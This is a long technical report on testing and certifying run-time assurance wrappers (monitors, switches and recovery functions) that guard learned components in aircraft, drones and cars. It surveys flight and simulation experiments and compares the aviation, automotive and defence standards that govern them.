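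A developer can limit the risk while evidence accumulates by releasing an update to a few vehicles first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes such a scheme, called confidence bootstrapping. Safe operation at each stage supports a prediction for a limited period ahead, and the developer expands the fleet as the predictions improve. One hundred cars, each driving ten hours a day, would complete the 3,000 hours needed to check the hazard rate in the opening example in three days. The same cars would take 82 years to check the accident rate directly. A fleet of 100,000 cars could do it in a month, but a developer with monthly updates would then be ready to release the next version.

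## Testing the assembled system in simulation, in flight and on the road

A monitor, a switch and a recovery function can each pass their own tests and still fail when combined, so engineers also have to test the assembled system. Each new monitor multiplies the number of cases to test.

### How the cases multiply

Suppose an unmanned aircraft has five operating phases (taxi, take-off, cruise, approach and landing) and its testers choose four kinds of weather. That makes 20 cases. If the wrapper has three monitors and each can be silent, alarming or failed, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations of monitor states, and the 20 cases become 540. A fourth monitor would raise the total to 1,620.

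Pairwise testing cuts this number. Testers choose the cases so that any two conditions, such as fog and landing, or fog and a failed first monitor, occur together in at least one test. The method assumes that most faults appear when just two conditions coincide. This example has 128 such pairs. Twenty of them pair a phase with a type of weather, and each test can cover only one of those 20, so the testers need at least 20 tests. If they choose the monitor states carefully, the same 20 tests also cover the other 108 pairs.

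This greatly reduces the number of tests but leaves many combinations untested. Phase, weather and the state of any one monitor can combine in 60 ways, and 20 tests cover only 20 of them. If a fault appears only when the height monitor has failed during a landing in fog, the tests will probably miss it. They also cover at most 20 of the 27 possible combinations of monitor states.

A pairwise table also omits the order and timing of the monitors' states. The monitors can change from any of their 27 joint states to any of the other 26, which gives 702 possible changes, or 14,040 across the five phases and four kinds of weather. At three minutes a run, simulating each change once would take 29 days. The testers would still have tried only one interval between alarms, and would not have tested control passing back and forth several times in a run.

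### Tests that only a wrapper needs

Testers have to make each monitor fail on purpose, in several ways. A monitor can stay silent, raise an alarm constantly, repeat an old reading or respond too late. Repeating an old reading is especially dangerous because a distance monitor that keeps reporting 80 m looks healthy. Three monitors with four faults each give 12 single faults, and testers need to inject each one both when the learned component is behaving well and when it is creating a hazard, since a silent monitor makes no difference until there is something to detect.

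Alarms can also conflict. A test that checks only whether the switch followed its ranking of dangers will pass even if the ranking is wrong, so testers also need to look at where the aircraft ended up.

Handover during a manoeuvre needs its own tests because the recovery function may start from a difficult state. Many controllers add up past errors and correct for the total. If such a controller runs in the background before a handover, its commands have no effect, so the total can keep growing. When it takes over, it may apply a very large correction. The learned component can have a similar problem when control returns to it, for example if it still uses an obstacle position stored before the recovery began.

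Computing load can delay the handover. Suppose a computer has 100 milliseconds for each cycle. In ordinary operation, the learned component takes 60 and the monitors take 25, so the system meets its deadline. But if planning the recovery takes another 30 milliseconds, the total is 115, and the computer misses its deadline at the moment of handover, a failure that tests of ordinary operation would never reveal, however long they ran.

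### Searching for failures in simulation

Testers cannot try every case, so they use search tools to choose the most informative ones. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes VerifAI, an open-source toolkit that starts with a written description of the situations a system may meet. The paper applies it to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line. The description covered times from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., rain, cloud, starting positions up to 8 m either side of the centre line and headings up to 30 degrees off it.

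VerifAI picks a situation, runs it in a flight simulator and scores how close the aircraft came to breaking a requirement. If the limit is 2.5 m from the centre line, a run that strays 0.5 m has 2 m to spare and a run that strays 2.4 m has only 0.1 m. Both runs pass, but the second suggests where to look for a failure. The tool can also run the system with its monitor, so testers can search for cases in which the aircraft exceeds the limit without the monitor raising an alert.

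Torfah and colleagues used 500 simulations to train a monitor for TaxiNet. The first version's inputs were the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow caused the network to make errors. In many simulations the aircraft still left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where skid marks hid the centre line. Changing the alarm threshold could not have solved this, because none of the monitor's inputs indicated skid marks.

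The team therefore built a second monitor that also tracked skid marks over the last ten time steps. After ten steps on the marks, it handed control to a recovery controller, a simple stand-in for a human pilot, which steered the aircraft back to the centre. TaxiNet took over again once the aircraft had passed the marks. The team shows example runs but gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate. The simulator supplied the skid-mark information, but a real aircraft would need a detailed runway map or another vision system, which engineers would also have to test.

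Even a rough table of conditions can be large. In this example, sixteen times of day, six kinds of cloud, four levels of rain, eight starting positions and the presence or absence of skid marks make 6,144 combinations. Torfah and colleagues say a good monitor would need finer categories.

NASA's SYSAI searches mainly near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) applies it to a similar taxiing system, where each simulated run takes about three minutes. SYSAI builds a statistical model that predicts the result of a run from its starting conditions. It then chooses new runs close to the predicted boundary and uses their results to improve the model.

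This saves time, as a simple example shows. Suppose an aircraft taxis safely if it starts close to the centre line but fails if it starts too far to the right, and testers want to locate the boundary to within 0.1 m over a range of 8 m. Testing every 0.1 m takes 80 runs, or four hours. Halving the remaining range with each run takes only seven runs, or 21 minutes. The same idea helps SYSAI, although its problem is harder because the boundaries can curve through many dimensions.

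He and Schumann found that the system's success rate fell after 2 p.m., when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. The network's training images were all taken at 9 a.m. The team added a rule that allows the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. Testers should concentrate on the last half hour of that period, when the success rate is already falling.

The team also compared two networks with different weaknesses. The first generally performed better with dirt on the lens but failed when the dirt covered certain parts of the image. The second performed worse overall but was less sensitive to the dirt's position. In the team's design, the monitor can switch between the networks and uses the trusted fallback only if neither is suitable.

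This keeps the system available for longer but requires more tests. Adding a second network to a system with one network and a fallback raises the number of possible handovers from two to six. Some of the switching rules also depend on the network's estimate of the aircraft's distance from the centre line, so an error in that estimate can change when the system switches. He and Schumann added a rule against frequent switching and a gradual handover to avoid sudden changes in steering. They list harmful jolts during switching as a subject for further work.

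A search of this kind does not measure how often a system fails in service. Even if 60 of 100 runs near a boundary fail, the failure rate in service may be tiny, because the system may rarely come near that boundary. To estimate the rate in service, testers need a separate set of runs chosen to match expected use.

### The Collins Aerospace demonstrations

The taxiing demonstration described earlier, with its deliberately ill-trained networks, was part of Assured Autonomy, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Collins Aerospace says its team worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, and used a Boeing taxiing platform.

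The demonstration tested whether the wrapper could handle a faulty network, but the wrapper's own monitors can also fail. As Cofer describes the design, the satellite monitor works out the aircraft's position from its speed and direction, and the camera monitor periodically corrects the result. The inertial monitor, which takes over if the other two are unavailable, starts from the better of their estimates. An error in the camera monitor could therefore spread to both others. A useful test would shift the camera monitor's answer by 2 m just before a correction and then cut off the satellite signal and the camera. The remaining estimates might then agree on the wrong position.

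*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the team's later demonstration of collision avoidance, which used a test aircraft and a second aircraft as the intruder. A neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route around the intruder. The wrapper predicted where both routes would lead, checked whether each kept the aircraft far enough apart, and chose one. It could reject a bad route before the aircraft began to fly it, whereas the taxiing wrapper had to wait until the predicted position looked unsafe.

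The cases included different encounter angles, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. As with the taxiing runs, Cofer gives no count of flights or interventions. Both collision-avoidance planners depended on the position that the intruder broadcast. If that position were wrong, both routes available to the wrapper could be bad, so a false broadcast is an important fault to inject.

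Separately, the team used Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks, to examine Boeing's collision-avoidance network. They confirmed that the aircraft would always turn away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. They also found a case in which the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A flight test could easily miss such a case, but engineers who know about it can fly or simulate it to see whether the wrapper chooses the backup route.

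### Formation flight and the VISTA aircraft

VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test experimental flight controls. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed a hypothetical test in which a neural network would fly VISTA, or a similarly equipped Learjet, into formation with another aircraft. They wanted to find safety requirements before anyone built the system.

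The design has three layers of protection. A filter changes the network's commands to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. The test aircraft's own envelope monitor turns off the experimental software if a value such as the load factor or angle of attack exceeds its limit. A safety pilot watches both and can take control at any time.

The layers can interfere with each other. If the filter commanded a turn hard enough to exceed one of the envelope monitor's limits, the monitor would turn off both the filter and the network, and the pilot would have to finish avoiding the other aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the filter to work within those limits. Testers would need to start close encounters at different speeds and bank angles to check that it does.

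The team lists six hazards and 14 common scenarios that could lead to them. Loss of the GPS signal, for example, could contribute to a collision, a departure from the permitted airspace and a failed mission. Testing the collision and boundary protections separately would not show what happens when both lose their position data at once.

The proposed tests add one difficulty at a time. A scripted controller can fly the aircraft predictably towards a limit before the network flies it. The other aircraft can first be a computer simulation, then a ground simulator with a human pilot, and finally a real aircraft. The tests cover collision avoidance, the boundary and both together, and then compare a network trained without the filter to one trained with it. This comparison is important because a network trained with a filter may learn to rely on its corrections.

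Others have since flown a related wrapper on VISTA, but with a human pilot in place of the network. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 test points over five flights in September 2024. Their software, Guardrails, repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It calculates the smallest safety margin h during that manoeuvre and blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

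command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh).

When h reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The number β sets how early the blending begins. If β were 0.01 per foot, the backup would supply about 5 per cent of the command at a margin of 300 feet and half of it at 70 feet. Blending avoids a sudden handover, but the aircraft spends time flying on a mixture of two commands, and testers have to check that the mixture is safe and feels acceptable. The team tuned the backup manoeuvre using simulations and pilots' comments.

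In the altitude test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb above this range and then to descend below it, but Guardrails kept the aircraft within it. In another test, the pilot pulled hard on the stick to try to exceed a limit of 4 g. Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g.

The team's simplified model had predicted that limiting the command would be enough, because in the model the load approaches the commanded value gradually and never exceeds it. The real aircraft must have responded in some way that the model leaves out. Engineers could allow for this by setting the command limit slightly below the true limit, but they needed a flight to learn how far below.

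Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, treating the small overshoots as acceptable. Even if the tests were independent and typical of later use, 14 successes would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 19 per cent. The tests also do not cover some starting conditions. The backup manoeuvre assumes that the aircraft is upright, so the design does not allow for a pilot or network having rolled it upside down. Another useful test would approach a boundary head-on, where a left turn and a right turn are equally short and a small error might make the software switch between them.

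*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which a related filter supervised a neural network controller on a detailed model of VISTA. Engineers had built that model from flight data and included time delays, which made it a harder test than the simple model they used to design the filter. In the scenario, another aircraft approached and the filter had to steer VISTA away. Neither this simulation nor the flight experiment combined the network with the real aircraft, and a test with both could reveal problems that neither experiment could show.

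### NASA's drone flights

NASA has flown a wrapper with several monitors and recovery actions on an eight-rotor drone at its Langley test range. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, describes two phases of flights. In the first phase (61 flights, August 2021 to July 2022), the wrapper recorded what it would have done but could not control the drone. It was able to control the drone in the second phase (54 flights, July 2022 to October 2023). The autopilot was an ordinary commercial product rather than a neural network, so the flights did not test how the wrapper would work with a learned component.

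The monitors checked for nearby obstacles, low battery, loss of the pilot's radio link, poor satellite navigation and conditions that could lead to a loss of control. The wrapper could order the drone to land immediately, fly to an assigned landing point or hover. If several monitors raised alarms, landing immediately took priority, followed by flying to the landing point and then hovering.

On flight 97 the wrapper intervened four times: twice to hover near a building, once to send the drone to a landing point and once to land it immediately. On flight 115 the wrapper intervened six times and the autopilot once. These counts are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the team had designed the routes to run into hazards. The team used virtual buildings and crowds and had the software assume a constant strong wind to raise the calculated risk of losing control.

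The wrapper handled the conflicts that arose as its designers intended. In the fourth intervention on flight 97, the drone was over a dense virtual crowd and between two virtual buildings. One monitor called for an immediate landing and another for hovering, and the wrapper selected landing. This confirmed that the software followed its ranking, but not that descending over a crowd was safer than hovering. The same event also tested returning control to the wrapper while both alarms were already active. When the pilot reconnected it, it immediately ordered the drone to descend.

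On flight 115, the autopilot briefly lost its data link to the ground station and began its own emergency procedure. The drone headed for a landing point, although the wrapper was not recommending any action. The pilot disconnected the wrapper, made the drone hover and waited about a minute for the signal to recover. Nothing went badly wrong, but the autopilot's procedure took precedence over the wrapper's commands, so the two could have conflicted if an obstacle alarm had followed. Ancel and colleagues say work has begun on coordinating independent safety functions, including a system for avoiding other aircraft.

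A longer NASA report shows which faults the team left for the laboratory. Before passing on a command, another program checked that the autopilot could carry it out safely in its current state. This program never rejected a command in flight because the wrapper never produced an invalid one. The team had tested the rejections on the ground and was adding a routine to inject faults at start-up so that it could repeat this test on each flying day. The team also avoided damaging the motors or autopilot in flight, so the flights did not show how the wrapper would respond to a real motor failure.

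Even with more than 100 flights, NASA tested each type of hazard on its own but only some of the combinations. The five main hazards can form 26 combinations of two or more, ten of them pairs, without counting different orders. That is far fewer than the 540 cases in the opening example.

The recovery actions also had limited testing. After an intervention, the pilot usually took over within seconds and flew the drone past the hazard, so that one flight could include several tests. Ancel and colleagues say the flights were not intended to test how the autopilot performed after it changed mode. The wrapper also relied on the same autopilot for recovery. If that autopilot could no longer control the drone, an order to land would be useless. The team notes that a full design would have a separate, trusted controller for this case.

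On this equipment, the software produced results at least once a second, and the team saw no significant delays. But delays and navigation errors that are acceptable separately can together use up the drone's safety margin. The obstacle monitor raised an alarm when the drone came within 15.2 m of a building. It checked twice a second, and a decision could take another second, so a drone flying at 5 m/s might travel 7.5 m before the switch acted. Navigation error could reach 10 m before the navigation monitor declared a failure. Together, these could total 17.5 m, which exceeds the 15.2 m margin. With the usual navigation error of 1 to 2 m, at least 5.7 m would remain for stopping. Testers therefore need to combine poor navigation with slow responses instead of testing each alone.

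Virtual obstacles made the flights safer but did not test what happens when the map is incomplete. The wrapper compared the drone's position with a stored map that contained every virtual building, so it would have raised no alarm for a real building missing from the map. Ancel and colleagues therefore say that the virtual hazards gave good verification results but did not fully validate the system.

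### Moving to the road

Run-time assurance was still in its infancy in cars, according to He and Schumann, although the safety requirements were similar. Other drivers react to what the car does, a difficulty that tests in virtual buildings do not have. Recorded drives cannot show those reactions, so testers need simulated traffic that responds to the car, followed by tests on a closed track.

For example, suppose a slower car pulls in 15 m ahead and keeps a constant speed. The monitor and switch take one second to act, and the car behind then brakes at 8 m/s². At a closing speed of v m/s, the car behind needs v metres for the delay and v²/16 metres for braking, so it avoids a collision if v is no more than about 9.4 m/s. If extra computing load adds 0.3 seconds to the delay, the limit falls to about 8.3 m/s. Tests at 5 and 10 m/s would give the same results with and without the extra delay,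 but a few tests near 9 m/s would reveal it.

Cars can also contain safety systems from different companies, which may interfere with each other, as NASA's wrapper and autopilot could have. Before the Tempe crash, for example, Uber could have tested its software together with the Volvo's own emergency braking system instead of disabling that system. This would have taken more work but could have shown whether the two could operate at the same time.

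A manufacturer's statement that its car has an independent safety check describes only the design. To judge how well the check works, an assessor also needs to know which software version the company tested, which faults it injected, how many hazards the check missed and how often it intervened needlessly. Many miles without a crash cannot replace this information. If the learned driver creates one hazard every 10,000 hours, a million hours of driving will test the monitor only about 100 times.

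## What standards and test authorities ask for

Safety rules generally require more evidence where a failure could do more harm. In aviation, every function gets a development assurance level from A to E. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones, and E for those with no effect on safety. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

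### Dividing the levels between model and monitor

Higher levels also require stricter tests. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. These tests reveal little about a neural network, which performs much the same arithmetic on every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can reach 100 per cent coverage. Developers therefore cannot raise a network from level C to level A by doing more of the usual testing.

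Adding a monitor can lower the assurance level that a learned component must meet. ASTM's standard cites an SAE guideline, ARP4754A, for assessing safety. The guideline allows lower levels when a catastrophe would require errors in two independent parts. Either one part meets level A and the other at least level C, or both meet level B. A designer could therefore assign level A to a conventional monitor and level C to the network it guards. The network would need a higher level if it could cause harm that the monitor does not prevent and that is too serious for level C.

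According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the wrapper's input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function must all have the level that the learned component's job calls for, so if a network does a level A job, all four need level A. ASTM sets no minimum for the network itself, but a designer who applied both documents to a catastrophic hazard would apparently still have to bring the network up to level C.

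To use the lower level, designers have to show that the two parts will not fail for the same reason. ARP4754A separates independence of function, which guards against the same mistake in both sets of requirements, from independence of development, which guards against the same mistake in both designs. The geometric check on runway corners shows how a shared source of data can defeat a monitor. The landing software and the check both use the runway's recorded dimensions. If the database overstated the runway's length and width by 10 per cent, a position 10 per cent too far away would fit the corners perfectly, and the check would pass it.

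The monitor must also keep working when the network malfunctions. Nagarajan and colleagues say designers should protect it from corruption by unassured data. If the monitor and the network share a computer, testers can make the network exceed its allotted time or write outside its allotted memory, then check whether the monitor still runs on schedule.

### What ASTM F3269-21 asks of each part

ASTM approved the current text of F3269-21 in July 2021. Under this standard, a part is "assured" when there is enough evidence that its developers worked with acceptable rigour, and all four parts of the wrapper must be assured.

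The input manager must check data from an unassured source before passing them on. One method, dynamic consistency, checks measurements from separate sensors against a known model of how they should relate. If satellite navigation shows a small aircraft covering a kilometre in five seconds while its airspeed sensor reads 50 m/s, no plausible wind explains the difference, so the input manager should not pass the position to the monitor as sound.

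The monitor must always give the switch one unambiguous choice. A design with several monitors therefore needs a clear order of priority, although the standard leaves its programming to the designers. The recovery function may keep the aircraft working at a reduced level instead of ending the flight, and a person can serve as the recovery function.

An FAA software specialist contributed an example in which an autopilot keeps learning in flight. A conventional recovery function backs it up, and the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke. European guidance and the FAA's first approvals, however, cover only models that stop learning before they enter service.

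The standard does not cover hardware and software integration, so designers need other evidence that the computer can still meet its deadlines at handover. The 2017 edition also advised manufacturers to design, test and validate the complex function to work as intended. Repeated activation of the recovery function during one mission might indicate that the complex function was performing badly. Testers can still use this advice, because they can easily record a rising number of interventions per flight.

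### Testing monitors in flight control

Aviation used monitors long before it used neural networks. SAE International's *Validation and Verification Process Steps for Monitors Development in Complex Flight Control* (ARP6539, 2017) is a 12-page recommended practice for verifying and validating such monitors. SAE reaffirmed it in August 2022. It covers flight control in general rather than machine learning.

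*Flight control laws and air data monitors* (Ziehm, 2024), a study for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives a better idea of what such testing involves. It reports work by the manufacturer Liebherr-Aerospace, which used a simulated fly-by-wire aircraft from the Technical University of Berlin. The team proposed 24 monitors for flight control laws, the formulas that turn a pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. Five checked limits such as bank angle, ten checked the aircraft's behaviour, six checked commands, and three compared the commands with those from a separately designed set of control laws.

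The team required the monitors to be independent of the normal control laws, much simpler than those laws, and able to work in any foreseeable operating condition. The monitors also had to react only to catastrophic failures. This reduces needless interventions, but it means that a monitor working as designed may not react to an error that passengers would find very alarming.

The study planned separate tests for effectiveness and robustness. In an effectiveness test, testers start from a chosen flight condition, insert an error in the control laws and fly a set of manoeuvres to see whether the monitor detects the error. A robustness test checks whether the monitor triggers needlessly during abrupt manoeuvres, turbulence or icing. The monitor that blanked the displays on American Airlines Flight 903 might have passed every effectiveness test, but a robustness test with a fast roll could have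 exposed its flaw.

Ziehm also distinguishes errors that occur regardless of the input from errors that only some inputs trigger. Testers can imitate the first kind by overwriting the output, for instance by driving a control surface to its limit. For the second kind, the team had to alter the source code. A learned component's worst errors are often of the second kind, such as TaxiNet's trouble with skid marks, so a test that only overwrites the network's output may make the monitor look more effective than it is. No single line of code produces these errors, but testers can instead train a network badly on purpose, as the Collins team did with its morning images.

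### When EASA lets a monitor fill a gap

EASA is more specific about what a monitor can make up for. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA asks developers for learning assurance, which is evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model can handle new inputs. It also asks for explainability, so that engineers and users can understand the model's results. EASA accepts that some projects will not fully meet these objectives, because people cannot always see inside the "AI black box".

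Developers may cover the remaining risk by monitoring the model's output and falling back on a conventional system. They may also let the user switch the function off where that makes sense. But these measures can fill gaps only in learning assurance and explainability. If a team could not explain why its landing network misread certain runways, a monitor might help, but the team would still have to complete its safety assessment and its work on information security and ethics.

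EASA expects developers to plan all the other work first and then decide whether what remains calls for a monitor. The decision depends on how well they have covered the two sets of objectives, any experience in service, how much the system does without a person, and how critical the model is. Any monitor then becomes part of the safety assessment, and developers may have to prove that it is sufficiently independent of the model.

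For now, EASA accepts no level A or B items inside a machine-learning constituent, its term for a model together with the data processing around it. It also forbids lowering the level of any item inside the constituent, so a monitor cannot make a level A landing network acceptable. The rule is less clear about a monitor outside the constituent, which could justify assigning the network level C from the start under ARP4754A. Bezzecchi and colleagues take the strict view that a network does not get a lower level simply for being one part of a larger system.

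Some monitoring may not earn credit because it is compulsory. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, read certification guidance as requiring systems to monitor environmental conditions during operation and check that those conditions match the training data. On that reading, an operational design domain monitor meets a basic requirement, and the developer cannot also use it to make up for missing evidence about the model.

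These rules are still changing. EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. The new issue covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all. In November 2025, EASA also formally proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In the meantime, EASA deals with early applications through special conditions based on the concept paper.

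### The unfinished joint standard

SAE and EUROCAE, the European body that writes aviation equipment standards, have had a joint committee on machine learning since 2019. SAE's first ballot on the committee's main standard, ARP6983/ED-324, drew about 1,800 comments. Slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication date, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

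The draft covers models that learn from labelled examples before entering service and do not change afterwards. Developers may use it up to level C, but the committee has not agreed on what should apply when the hazard assessment calls for level A or B. For air traffic control systems, the draft allows one level higher than EASA's 2024 paper, which excludes the ground equivalent of level C. A developer could therefore follow the draft for a system at that level and still fall outside what EASA had said it would accept.

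These ceilings also apply to learned monitors, which are themselves machine-learning constituents and so could reach level C at most under the draft. But under ASTM's approach, a monitor that guards a level A function needs level A. Nobody currently has an accepted way to bring a learned monitor to that level, which rules out autoencoders and box monitors for the most dangerous jobs even without a ban on machine learning. That leaves conventional checks on position, height or geometry.

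The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, in which a small neural network suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The pilot makes the decision, which helped keep the function at a low level, D. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would be enough, but the network still had to meet level D in full, even though it was only one part of a larger program.

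The FAA also worries that the draft standard focuses more on how developers build a model than on how the finished model behaves. It wants figures for the deployed model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes, and its behaviour outside the design domain. A monitor may make bad behaviour outside the domain less dangerous, but it doesn't provide any of these figures.

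### Road vehicles and weapons

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, also grades its requirements from A to D, but D is the strictest. Designers can divide a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts. One permitted division keeps one part at level D and requires only ordinary quality management for the other, whereas aviation sets a minimum of level C. In principle, a conventional monitor and its brakes could therefore carry the whole level D requirement, and the learned driver would need only ordinary quality management.

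However, each part must be able to satisfy the original requirement alone. Suppose the requirement is that the car must not hit a pedestrian. The laser monitor that Terrosi and colleagues tested prevented too few crashes to meet that requirement alone, however carefully its developers had written the code.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the car industry's approach to safety to cover AI. It calls for an assurance argument explaining why the evidence shows that the AI system is safe. It also covers the system's architecture, training data, testing and operation. UL 4600, first published in April 2020, calls for a similar argument, or safety case, for an entire autonomous vehicle. It sets no required number of test miles or maximum miss rate for a monitor. A developer can claim as much credit for a monitor as the safety case supports, and an independent assessor judges whether the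 argument holds. This flexibility suits unusual designs, but two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same monitor.

The US Defense Department's requirements are most detailed for updates. Its Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires developers to repeat software tests after a change to confirm that critical safety features still work. These tests must also identify any new operating states and new transitions between states. Testers must then examine the system's behaviour in each new state, and may have to repeat operational testing of the whole system. The 2023 edition applies to weapons, not to all military uses of AI.

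Adding a monitor creates new states, such as "recovering" and "monitor failed", so it would trigger this extra testing. Retraining a network can change its behavior considerably without adding any states, so testers who rely on the list of states could miss the change.

### Comparing the answers

| Document | Can a monitor reduce the evidence needed for the model? | Can the monitor be learned? | What needs checking after an update? |
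|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269-21 | Yes, it can replace or supplement conventional assurance | Only if designers can assure it to the required level | As little as possible if only the learned component changes |
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Only for gaps in learning assurance and explainability | Not at level A or B | Every objective that an impact analysis shows the change affects |
| Draft ED-324 / ARP6983 | The model must still meet the objectives for its level | Up to level C | Not final |
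| ISO 26262 with ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, if the monitor is independent and sufficient alone | Yes, with a supporting argument | The affected parts of the safety argument |
| UL 4600 | As far as the safety case supports it | Yes, with a supporting argument | The affected parts of the safety case |
| Defense Department directive 3000.09 | It offers no explicit credit | It has no specific rule | Safety features, plus any new operating states |

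The sharpest disagreement is over updates. ASTM wants to keep them easy, but under EASA's approach, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, even moving an unchanged model to a different onboard computer calls for an impact analysis, and the earlier approval does not carry over automatically. EASA also expects organisations to keep assessing safety from data collected in service.

ASTM's approach is sound when designers have a proof that holds whatever the learned component does, but when they rely on tests to establish the monitor's coverage, the results of Terrosi and colleagues support EASA's caution.

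### The dispute over credit

Developers see run-time assurance as a way to use functions that would otherwise never be used in flight. Nagarajan and colleagues, who include specialists from Boeing and the FAA, argue that conventional approval can cost too much, or be impossible when a supplier will not release its source code. They expect small aircraft to benefit, because owners could fit safety features that are now too expensive to certify. They also note that any assurance work the learned component's makers have already done can earn partial credit, so designers do not have to treat the component as a complete black box.

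Cost matters particularly for learned components. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if Europe and the United States ask for different evidence, developers may have to certify everything twice and could give up on machine learning. Excessive caution also reduces safety when it keeps functions that would prevent accidents out of aircraft.

Pilots and regulators worry about the opposite mistake, in which a developer trains a network, examines it only briefly, and then presents the paperwork for a well-verified monitor as if it covered both. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers systems unsuitable for such uses if nobody can follow their decision-making. The association adds that calling a system "AI" does not justify a lower level of control. EASA likewise insists that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations.

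EASA's policy on software tools suggests a fairer way to decide how much credit a monitor should get. Under the policy, a tool may not need qualification if an organisation fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does if people rely on the outputs without that check. The policy covers tools that organisations use rather than components that fly the aircraft, but the same reasoning applies to monitors. Sha's sorting check confirms every result, so the fast program needs hardly any evidence of its own. The feature boxes in the runway study caught only about a fifth of the detector's errors, so they would barely reduce the evidence the detector needs.

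The developers and the assessors often have different monitors in mind. One of the developers' examples is a German cargo drone that flies low over unpopulated land. Its monitor compares the aircraft's position with a boundary and ends the flight if the aircraft crosses it, so an assessor can judge the protection without knowing much about the autopilot. The assessors' fears apply much more to a camera network over a busy runway, because no simple check can confirm the network's output.

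The FAA's roadmap for AI favours starting with drones, cargo flights and experimental aircraft. These flights could show whether monitors intervene and miss problems as often as their developers predicted, before anyone claims credit for them on an airliner.
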